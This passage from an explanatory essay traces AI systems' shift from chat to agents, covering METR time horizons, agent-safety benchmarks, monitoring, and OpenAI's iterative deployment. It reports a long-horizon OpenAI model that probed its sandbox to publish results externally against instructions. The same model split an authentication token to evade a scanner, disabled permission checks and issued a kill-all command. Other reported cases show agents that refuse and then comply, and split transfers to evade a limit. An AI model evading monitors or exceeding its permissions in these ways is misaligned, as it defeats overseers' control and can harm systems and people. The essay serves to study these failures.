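The cap also limited the number of turns, not their length, so it would not have restricted the long-running agents that came later. A turn in Bing Chat contained one reply and perhaps a few searches, but an agent that works for eight hours on one instruction has also used only one turn.

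### Long conversations wear down safeguards

OpenAI described a related weakness in *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025 after several cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute mental crises. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period, give an answer that goes against its training.

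The chatbot in OpenAI's example uses no tools, and the person reads every message, so two of the usual explanations for harm by agents don't apply. The example also weakens the idea that a human reader makes each output safe, because the reader is the person at risk. The model would pass a safety test of one question and one answer, because it would give the hotline number.

OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards for long conversations and looking for ways to make them work across more than one. The Decoder reported its later claim that an updated GPT-5 was over 95 per cent reliable in longer and more difficult conversations. The figure is OpenAI's own, for conversations it chose. OpenAI was still working on the problem in May 2026, when it published *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, about spotting risk that builds up gradually.

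### What METR's sixteen hours measure

METR's best-known measurement is the length of task a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. METR publishes current figures and explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

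METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then puts the model in a scaffold, runs it six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, and fits a curve that can be written like this:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

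Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability of success is one half. A hypothetical model with a horizon of four hours and a $\beta$ of 0.7 would complete about 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour ones.

METR's figure for GPT-4, released in March 2023, was 3.5 minutes. GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. On 8 May 2026, METR added a figure of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so this last figure roughly marks the limit of what METR could reliably measure.

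These figures measure how difficult a task is by how long it takes people. METR says they don't measure how long an agent can act by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one might finish sixteen hours' worth of human work in an afternoon. An agent can also run for days on something it never finishes. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

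Whether a model succeeds depends about as much on the particular task as on its length, so the time horizon isn't a strict cutoff, either. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The exact figures are fairly uncertain. METR first put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, then at 3 hours 34 minutes for the same model after adding more tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less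 than 10 per cent in every version. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also change the trend.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon of 3.5 minutes lies near the bottom of that flat stretch. Some of the rise since then therefore reflects only a small increase in difficulty, while the rise from half an hour to many hours reflects a larger one.

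METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since they are self-contained and software can score the results. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

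The technology writer Ramez Naam makes the strongest case against reading METR's chart as a description of real work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. By METR's measure, Mythos Preview completes four-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. Naam uses data that Google and OpenAI released about their own researchers' use of agents, and calculates that the agents reach 80 per cent only on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and broken tools.

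Part of the gap comes from who the agents are compared with. METR's professionals start without knowing the project, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would cut Mythos Preview's four hours to 24 minutes, which is not far from 16. But when Naam compares the company data with what the trend predicts for newer models, he finds gaps of 33-fold and 41-fold, which are too large for the difference in speed alone to explain.

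The company data look less bleak at a success rate of one half. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the company's agents went from completing 23 per cent of research tasks worth two to four hours of human work to 46 per cent. They did much better at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25 per cent). Even on Naam's reading, agents now finish some jobs that take far more steps than a chat session did in 2023. They fail at many others, but an agent that fails after three hours has still been taking actions for that long.

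### From a user's message to a timer

In March 2023, Altman had said, "It waits for someone to give it an input." Developers using the API could already have a timer send the input instead, and in January 2025 OpenAI gave ordinary subscribers a way to schedule requests through a ChatGPT feature called Tasks. A user could ask for a news summary every morning, and ChatGPT's software would send the request to the model at the chosen time each day. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent extended scheduling to jobs that involved using websites.

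With Tasks, the user still decided what the model should do and when. Pulse, which OpenAI first offered in September 2025 to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan, left some of those decisions to the model. Overnight, ChatGPT picked subjects that seemed relevant based on the user's saved memories and past chats, and on their email and calendar if they had connected them. It looked the subjects up and presented the results in the morning. The user had agreed to receive a briefing but had not asked for anything in it. Pulse depended on the chatbot's memory, without which the model would have had no basis for choosing what to look up.

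Early in 2026, a free program called OpenClaw, by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, made always-on personal agents popular. People installed it on their own computers and messaged it through services such as WhatsApp, but it also ran without being messaged. Every half hour, by default, its software prompted the model to go through a checklist and contact the user only if something needed attention.

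Suppose the list includes "watch for changes to my flight". At 2.30 in the morning the software runs the model, which checks the inbox, finds nothing and stops. At 3.00 the software runs it again, and it finds a cancellation. Depending on what the user has permitted, the model may write a message or book another flight while the user is asleep.

That comes to 48 runs a day without a message from the user, and many of them last only seconds. These short, timed runs, connected by stored notes, give OpenClaw much of the unprompted activity that Smith had thought language models lacked. The model still acts only when it receives an input, but the input no longer has to come from a person.

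Running models this much is expensive, as Smith had expected, but companies have proved willing to pay. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000 worth.

OpenAI also measured how long the agents ran each day. The total per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent workdays" of eight hours, according to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is over 45 hours of running time per day, which is possible because more than two-thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once. The total therefore doesn't show how long any single run lasted, but it does mean that nobody could have read every output as it appeared.

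### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, an account of what happened when its staff used a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. The company says that the persistence behind such results also gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

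In one internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a new and better way to lower the learning rate (how strongly each step changes the network) towards the end of training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit results publicly on GitHub. The software around it was supposed to block outside access, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and uploaded the result.

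OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. The leak helped the contestants and did not clearly hurt anyone, but OpenAI could not undo it. Earlier models had stopped trying to upload, so a test that ended at that point would have missed the behaviour.

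In the other detailed case, other systems had submitted private solutions to a problem, and the model tried to get at them through the software that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces that its program rejoined while running, so that the whole token never appeared in one place.

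The model wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was taking these steps to get around the scanner. A person who read each output, as a chatbot user does, would have seen this. But OpenAI's scanner checked actions one at a time, and half of a token doesn't look like a token on its own.

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use of the model, rebuilt the safeguards, and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a run went on, and trained this model to retain them. OpenAI had described a similar weakness in long ChatGPT conversations eleven months before, but now the forgotten instruction might concern what the model is allowed to do to a computer.

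OpenAI also built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can review what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false. Users also got better tools for inspecting long sessions. These changes bring a person back into the session, but only when the monitor flags a problem.

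To check the new system, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, without giving numbers, and that everything they missed was of low severity. In one missed case, the model started a second session of OpenAI's coding agent with the permission checks switched off, which the job didn't require. In another, it tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines, and failed. In a third, when its commands hung, it issued an order to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine. That case was of low severity partly by luck, because the order timed out before it took effect.

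OpenAI then restored limited internal access. When it published the account several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in this deployment. In the same month, however, OpenAI agents in a separate test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI says it deliberately made the first safeguards conservative and has since been adjusting them to interrupt people less often.

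## What did safety tests assume about how models would be used?

For years, researchers tested whether a language model was safe mostly by reading its replies. They sent it a harmful request, such as one for advice on planning an attack, and a person or another model judged whether the reply was harmful or a refusal. They usually reported a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model refused. A test of this kind that gives the model no tools is a chat-only evaluation. As late as October 2024, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues wrote in *AgentHarm* that researchers had studied models' resistance to misuse "almost exclusively" in chatbots.

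OpenAI's preparations for GPT-4 focused largely on the harm that could follow from people reading its output. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, which sets out the model's risks and what OpenAI did about them. In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk and disinformation, to test the model for dangerous behaviour. The card describes hate speech, advice on planning attacks, insecure code and convincing falsehoods. OpenAI responded partly by training the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. The card's list of risks included "interactions with other systems", but most of the list concerned what a reader might believe or do because of the text.

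Reading a model's output is the right test when the output itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon. The test also suited ChatGPT, which had no tools when OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI tested plugins separately before announcing them nine days later.

### ARC puts GPT-4 in a loop

OpenAI also arranged for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, to test whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself to other computers without human help. OpenAI called this risk speculative but thought it might become real with sufficiently advanced systems.

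ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let the model run code it wrote, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether such a program, running on a rented server with a little money and access to a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust.

ARC's team later described its methods in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). According to the report, the scaffold gave the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of possible actions, while a person watched and could step in. In one run, a researcher clicked and typed on the agent's instructions because the team had not yet built a browsing tool. That agent had a debit card with $250 on it and an account on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs.

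ARC concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources by itself. But ARC had tested an early version of the model and had not been able to train it for the tasks. Both limits weaken a negative result, because an agent may fail for lack of training or because the software that lets it act is poorly designed. ARC's team later compared the early version with the one OpenAI released, which completed a few more tasks. OpenAI had trained the released version further to be helpful and harmless, and the team suggested that this training might have improved its ability to act alone.

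### What a test result covers

A chat-only evaluation estimates the probability that a run of a model without tools ends in harm. Someone who sells an agent needs to know that probability for the model with the tools it will have.

One reason these can differ is that tools give the same text new effects, as with the `send_email` line that does nothing in a chat window. But the text itself may change too. In a chat, the model assigns a probability to each possible output $y$ given the user's request $x$. With tools, its input also contains the descriptions of the tools, $d_T$, and the results of earlier calls, $o_1,\dots,o_k$:

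$$p_\theta(y \mid x) \quad\text{becomes}\quad p_\theta(y \mid d_T, x, o_1,\dots,o_k)$$

The two expressions have the same parameters $\theta$ but different inputs. A model that learned to refuse after one kind of input may not refuse after another, so a good result in chat is evidence about an agent only to the extent that refusals carry over to agent use. Researchers can measure this by giving the same model similar requests with and without tools.

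ARC's result is limited in the same way. ARC tested an early version of GPT-4 with the tools it had built by then, so the result gave little evidence of what the released model might do with Auto-GPT's tools.

### The same models with and without tools

Two teams published such comparisons in October 2024. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote 110 openly malicious tasks, such as finding a forger and ordering a fake passport, and gave the models simulated tools for actions such as searching and sending email. For some of the tasks, they also wrote similar requests that a chatbot could answer in a single reply.

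*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) presents 100 harmful requests in two forms, as chat prompts and as browser tasks. A chat prompt might ask for an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, while the browser task named the recipient and gave the model a browser to send the email. Most of the browser tasks ran on imitation websites.

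The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that three models went along with when users simply asked. Andriushchenko and colleagues counted requests the model did not refuse, and Kumar and colleagues counted harmful behaviours the model attempted.

| Model | Andriushchenko and colleagues, chat | Andriushchenko and colleagues, with tools | Kumar and colleagues, chat | Kumar and colleagues, with a browser |
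|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.3 | 50.0 | 12 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.8 | 13.6 | 2 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 | 11.4 | 1 | 22 |

Each model complied more often when it had tools, but the size of the increase is much less certain. The percentages from Andriushchenko and colleagues are consistent with a set of 44 requests. If so, the whole difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from three requests. They also instructed the agent to use every tool it needed and not to ask the user questions, which may have encouraged it to comply. Both teams tested the same versions of these three models, yet GPT-4o with tools complied with half the requests in one study and three quarters in the other. The tasks, tools and scoring all differed, so neither figure is a general compliance rate for GPT-4o as an agent.

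Agents have to read long web pages, and long input might make a model less likely to refuse. Kumar and colleagues tested this by putting a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request. GPT-4o complied with 8 of the 100 requests, down from 12 without the page. Of the eight models tested, only Gemini 1.5 complied more often with the page. Kumar and colleagues suspected that refusal training had included few examples of agents at work.

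Some agents refused and then acted anyway. An agent built on OpenAI's o1-mini, asked to open an account under a false identity, wrote three times that it couldn't help and then began filling in a made-up name. A test that ended with the first reply would have counted this as a refusal. The software running an agent keeps prompting the model for its next action, so the model has to keep refusing. If it had a 90 per cent chance of refusing each time, independent of its earlier replies, it would have about a 65 per cent chance of acting at least once in ten prompts.

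### Rules the model had been given

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested ordinary requests that conflicted with a rule, whereas the users in these two studies wanted something harmful. It gave two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, the job of moving money in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum to get around the cap. In the paper's example, a user asks for a $2,000 transfer, described as an internal correction. Without tools, the model answered that this was over the limit. With a transfer tool, it sent $1,000 twice.

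Llama broke the rules in 63 per cent of runs when the request was plain, and in 85 per cent when the request presented the transfer as an internal adjustment. For Mistral, the figures were zero and 76 per cent.

Yu and colleagues overstate the change when they contrast these figures with "perfect compliance" in text. A chatbot without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, so its score on that measure had to be zero. Mistral's written advice also broke the rules in up to 18 per cent of replies, depending on the kind of request. The experiment does show that Llama could apply a rule correctly in writing and then break it once it had the tool, even though it was given the rule both times. The result comes from a single task and two models that were old by 2026.

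Yu and colleagues also argue that safeguards can hide bad behaviour. When the requests required some arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82 per cent of the runs where software blocked such transfers. In the runs where the software allowed them, it completed one in 41 per cent. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to the blocking, but the software blocked no transfers in the second set of runs. Counting attempts is still useful, because developers can learn from a blocked attempt what might happen if the block failed.

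### Which refusals carry over

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, October 2026) compared plain chat with tool use more carefully. It used 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, including both harmful and harmless requests. The prompts came in sets of three, with one version for plain chat and two for a model with tools. Simple programs checked each tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or leaving out a required approval.

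Their main measure ignores requests that the model would have gone along with in chat anyway:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

Alibaba's Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, it made an unsafe tool call in response to about 150 of those 289 requests, or 52 per cent. For the other four models, under ordinary prompting, the share ranged from 10 to 29 per cent.

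Cohere's Command R 7B had the lowest figure, but this is weak evidence that the model was safe. It called a tool for only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also seldom used tools for harmless requests. Making it better at using tools might worsen its safety score.

The comparison still doesn't fully isolate the effect of the tools, because the prompts for the tool versions named particular tools and so were worded differently. The five models were also open and modest in size, and leading commercial models may do better or worse.

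Gupta and colleagues then looked inside the networks for a pattern of activity associated with refusing. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker when the model had tools. In all five, unsafe calls were more likely when the pattern was weaker. But when the researchers restored the pattern to its strength in chat, most models still made more than half of their unsafe calls. When the change did prevent an unsafe call, the model had usually stopped using tools and seldom made a safer call instead. Refusal training seems to affect whether these models act more than how safely they act.

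### Is refusal the wrong thing to train?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, think that developers have been training and testing for the wrong thing. They call it a "category error" to make agents safe by teaching them to refuse. A piece of hate speech is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognise it from the text. An action may be harmful only because the user didn't authorise it. In their notation, an agent oversteps when

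$$\mathrm{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A$$

where $\mathrm{auth}(a)$ is the authority that action $a$ uses and $A$ is the authority the user granted. The line `delete_user(7731)` is fine if an administrator wants that account gone, and harmful if the user only wanted to see how deletion works. The characters are the same in both cases.

Refusal rates also don't show when an agent does what the user asked but uses more access than it needs, such as by opening a whole account to change one folder. Li and Zhao cite a study in which even strong models used only the access they needed for under 15 per cent of requests. In another study they cite, models trained to resist hidden instructions failed at the first step on 47 to 77 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 3 per cent for the model without that training. They conclude that training can't make actions safe, and that developers should give an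 agent only the permissions a task requires and have software outside the model check every action against them.

The strongest objection is that the model often has the information it needs. In the tasks of Andriushchenko and colleagues, the user says outright that they want a forged passport. A permission check would let the agent continue, because the user is allowed to search the web and send email. Something has to understand the request and refuse it. Li and Zhao partly accept this, since their definition of a safe action rules out obeying a malicious request, but a permission check alone wouldn't enforce that part of the definition.

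Instructions also change how often models refuse, which suggests that refusals have some bearing on how agents behave. When Andriushchenko and colleagues told GPT-4o to refuse malicious or illegal activity, its refusal rate as an agent rose from 48.9 to 82.6 per cent. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, replacing neutral instructions with explicit safety reminders reduced $\Delta$ from 25 to 3 per cent for Google's Gemma 3 27B and from 37 to 11 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 25 to 23 per cent for Mistral 7B.

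Li and Zhao's argument is stronger when a well-meaning user gives an agent more access than the job needs. A model can't follow a limit it hasn't been given, and Llama broke the bank's rules even though it had been given them. An outside check that rejects any transfer over $1,000 doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it would have accepted two transfers of $1,000, so it would also need a rule for detecting split transfers. Li and Zhao say they haven't solved the problem of specifying authority for open-ended tasks. Refusal training and outside checks catch different failures, so testing only one doesn't show how well the other works.

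### From testing models to testing safeguards

By 2024 OpenAI was including tests like ARC's in its own system cards. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it gave the model tools and asked it to do tasks such as loading another language model onto a rented server. GPT-4o completed some of the steps but failed all 100 trials of tasks that tested whether it could replicate itself and acquire resources. It also failed all ten trials on a set of machine-learning tasks from METR. It solved 19 per cent of the real software problems in SWE-bench on the first try, with the best extra training and public scaffolds that OpenAI had at the time. Testing it this way addresses one weakness of ARC's test, since a model that fails with a poor scaffold may succeed with a better one.

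OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o could not reliably act on its own. This was a finding about the model's capabilities, whereas a refusal rate measures how often a model declines requests. An agent that can't carry out a dangerous task is safe in that respect even if it never refuses, but only until a more capable model replaces it.

By 2026, outsiders were also examining the systems that developers use to control their agents. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and again in March 2026, the second time for Claude Opus 4.6. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security for agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In the notation above, these safeguards are a third term alongside the model and its tools. Chat-only evaluations did not need this term as long as they only had to check replies.

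### When tests reach real systems

Unlike a model that can only write replies, an agent with real tools can break into something during a test. *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues, 2023) warned early about this risk. In ARC's earlier tests, a person had watched each step, but Naihin and colleagues wanted to test AutoGPT automatically on the open internet, perhaps after every change to its code. They used GPT-3.5 as a monitor to review every action involving the web or the computer's files before AutoGPT carried it out. The monitor stopped the test if an action looked unsafe or had nothing to do with the task.

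In trials, the monitor caught 98.3 per cent of the bad actions, and 82.1 per cent of its alarms were correct. But the researchers had written the bad actions themselves. They had collected 1,965 real outputs from AutoGPT and found nothing unsafe in the 100 they checked. The trials therefore showed that the monitor could recognise misbehaviour its designers had thought of, at a time when real agents were producing very little misbehaviour.

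The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare statistics website in June 2026 was being tested at the time. Imitation tools would have kept it away from the real site, but they make a test less informative. Andriushchenko and colleagues say their imitation tools made the tasks easier and less realistic. Kumar and colleagues needed the real internet or other live websites for 23 of their 100 requests, and had team members watch those runs in case an agent was about to do something irreversible.

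## Did releasing chat first buy time before agents?

A test before release finds only the problems its designers think to look for, so OpenAI also relied on releasing systems in steps and learning from how people used them, a policy it calls iterative deployment. By that reasoning, a period of fairly harmless chat might give people time to prepare for more harmful agents, though OpenAI never quite made that argument. Depending on what counts as an agent, agents were released anywhere from before chat to more than two and a half years after it.

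### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, but at first published only a much smaller version because it was worried about malicious uses. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. Anyone could download these versions, so OpenAI could watch what happened but couldn't take a model back.

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and sold access through an API. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), signed by Jan Leike and seven colleagues, the company started with a private beta, reviewed what customers wanted to build, limited how much they could use the model, and let more people in as it grew more confident that it could detect misuse.

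OpenAI's main argument was that release had taught it things research had not. It had prepared for disinformation campaigns, but the hundreds of actors it stopped were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's outputs, because people running earlier influence campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand. In a pilot study, the caps had little effect on how often customers broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater risk.

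By February 2023 OpenAI was applying the argument to the whole future of AI. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition gives "people, policymakers, and institutions time" to understand the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* restates OpenAI's reasoning that people prepare better, technically and politically, when change is gradual and they have actual AI systems to think about.

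OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, explains why the company had moved away from its caution over GPT-2. OpenAI used to picture AGI arriving in one leap and treated earlier systems as practice for it. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version of the post that called the older caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. OpenAI's page now has "outsized", which sounds less like an admission that holding GPT-2 back was a mistake.

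### Did OpenAI promise a gap before agents?

None of these texts includes a promise of time between chatbots and agents. The 2022 post is about the misuse of text, and the February 2023 post doesn't discuss agents. The 2025 post mentions them when it discusses human control, but by then OpenAI was already selling its Operator agent. The closest thing to a schedule is a list of five levels of AI that Bloomberg attributed to OpenAI and the news article *AGI* reproduces. It puts chatbots at level 1 and agents at level 3 but gives no dates.

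In the February 2023 post, OpenAI also argued against simply waiting. In a passage reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, it wrote that many of its people thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning that AGI arrives soon and then improves slowly. If AGI arrives later, developers may by then have a lot of spare computing power, which they could use to improve it abruptly. So the extra time OpenAI hoped for in that passage would come mostly after the first AGI.

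Someone who says that chat bought time before agents is therefore applying OpenAI's general argument to a case that OpenAI did not single out. The claim is still worth checking, but it can mean two things. If a company releases chat on date $C$ and agents arrive on date $A$, the public gets a warning of

$$W = A - C$$

Suppose the company releases chat $c$ months earlier, and the excitement brings agents forward by $a$ months. The warning grows by $c-a$ months, but everyone has $a$ fewer months before agents arrive. With $c = 12$ and $a = 4$, the public has eight more months to get used to the technology, while researchers who were already working on agent safety lose four. OpenAI's defenders and critics could both be right, because the defenders tend to talk about the warning and the critics about the lost months.

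### From 113 days to 960

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The table counts from that date.

| System | Date | Days after ChatGPT | Who would count it as the first agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | December 2021 | Almost a year before | Anyone who accepts a research system that chooses tool calls in a loop |
| ChatGPT plugins | 23 March 2023 | 113 | Anyone who wants a company's product that acts for its users |
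| Auto-GPT | 30 March 2023 | 120 | Anyone who wants a program that sets its own tasks and continues without new messages |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | 785 | Anyone who wants a company's product that operates ordinary websites |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | 960 | Anyone who wants this within ChatGPT itself |

Auto-GPT came out 16 days after GPT-4, by the date given in Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?*. Two weeks later, Fortune (2023) reported that BabyAGI, a similar program, could plan and automatically run a campaign to gain Twitter followers. thezvi judged that Auto-GPT had accomplished next to nothing, which is a reason to date the arrival of agents later. But even Operator failed most tasks in a test of ordinary computer work, so someone who counts only competent agents might choose a date after Operator too.

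The starting point is also debatable. Developers had been using GPT-3 through the API since June 2020, almost three years before plugins. They had time to learn what a language model could do, but OpenAI wanted to give people time to adapt, and most of those people were not developers.

For security, 113 days is the most relevant figure, because OpenAI's testers found dangers in plugins, such as prompt injection and fraudulent email, that don't require a very competent agent. For jobs and the risks of long unsupervised work, the dates in 2025 are more useful, because an agent that gets stuck in a loop can't do a person's job.

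### What people did with the time

Few institutions can do much in 113 days, the time between ChatGPT's release and OpenAI's announcement of plugins. OpenAI spent longer than that testing and adjusting GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and was released in March 2023, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*. OpenAI had announced the plugins 54 days before Altman told senators in May 2023 that GPT-4 was a tool.

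The record looks much better if the period ends with the release of Operator. Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test AI for safety. In May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily committed to publish safety plans. The European Union's AI Act came into force that August, although the European Commission had proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

In December 2023, OpenAI published a paper on governing agents and its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The paper recommended, for example, that an agent should get a person's approval before some actions and that people should always be able to shut it down. The framework set out how OpenAI would track and guard against catastrophic risks from its models, and credited iterative deployment with improving the company's safety procedures. Both documents came out about nine months after plugins, too late to prepare anyone for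 them, but more than a year before Operator, which did ask for approval before it placed an order.

These preparations had not yet produced safeguards that OpenAI considered sufficient for much stronger models. In April 2025, three months after Operator's release, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* attributed the company's confidence so far to "our models' own limitations". Even without safeguards, its models had not been capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to change soon, partly because systems were becoming "increasingly agentic", and said that designing reliable safeguards would take a new level of planning. Its reasoning resembled the earlier claim that chatbots were safe because they were passive, but it relied on the models' limited abilities rather than their lack of access to other systems.

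### Why OpenAI didn't wait longer

When OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, it wrote that users had been asking for them since the chatbot's launch and that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas.

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the same month, suggests how much tools might add to a language model. It estimated how much American work language models could speed up. The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, had both people and GPT-4 judge whether a model would save workers time on each of 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. With a language model alone, workers could do about 15 per cent of all tasks significantly faster without loss of quality. With software built on top of the model, the share rose to between 47 and 56 per cent.

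The difference is even larger when Eloundou and colleagues count workers. Going by the human judgments, only 3 per cent of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to language models as they were. With additional software and other generative models, up to 49 per cent had at least half. (The Center for AI Safety told its readers that tools raised the share of exposed jobs from 14 to 46 per cent, but the paper's abstract gives its similar figures for tasks.)

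These are estimates of what was technically possible, and the paper doesn't predict when businesses would adopt the technology. "Software built on top" also doesn't have to mean an agent. The examples include a legal research service that finds relevant documents for a lawyer and a coding assistant whose suggestions a programmer accepts or rejects. A company could have earned some of this extra value without letting a model act by itself. OpenAI cited the paper in its plugin announcement as a reason to study the effects on jobs, not as its motive for selling plugins. Still, a company that believed these figures would have had a strong financial reason to sell more than chat.

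Waiting would also have meant trusting rivals to wait. Anthropic's connection to the automation service Zapier came about a week after the plugin announcement. A second company could offer something similar so soon partly because Zapier had already connected thousands of applications.

The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that Anthropic's model could now act "autonomously" through Zapier, but that word may be too strong. Zapier's current help page describes Claude as part of automated workflows, where it can summarise information, for example. If the 2023 connection worked the same way, the customer decided which actions followed and the model supplied the text.

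About a week before the plugin announcement, Leike publicly asked whether it was wise to rush language models into the economy. Willison quotes him calling them "quite immature technology" that "we" don't understand, and warning of "a lot of correlated failures".

Correlated failures happen together because they have the same cause. Suppose a thousand shops each use different software, and each program fails one day in a hundred. On a typical day, about ten shops have trouble, and their customers can go elsewhere. If all thousand use the same language model and it fails just as often, nothing goes wrong on most days, but on three or four days a year every shop has trouble at once.

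Leike didn't mention plugins, so it isn't clear whether he was objecting to his own employer's plans. He had signed the 2022 post in favour of learning from deployment. The two positions are compatible, since a company can learn from a small release without encouraging the whole economy to depend on it. OpenAI restricted plugins to a small group at first, but that didn't stop Auto-GPT.

### Did the release speed up the race?

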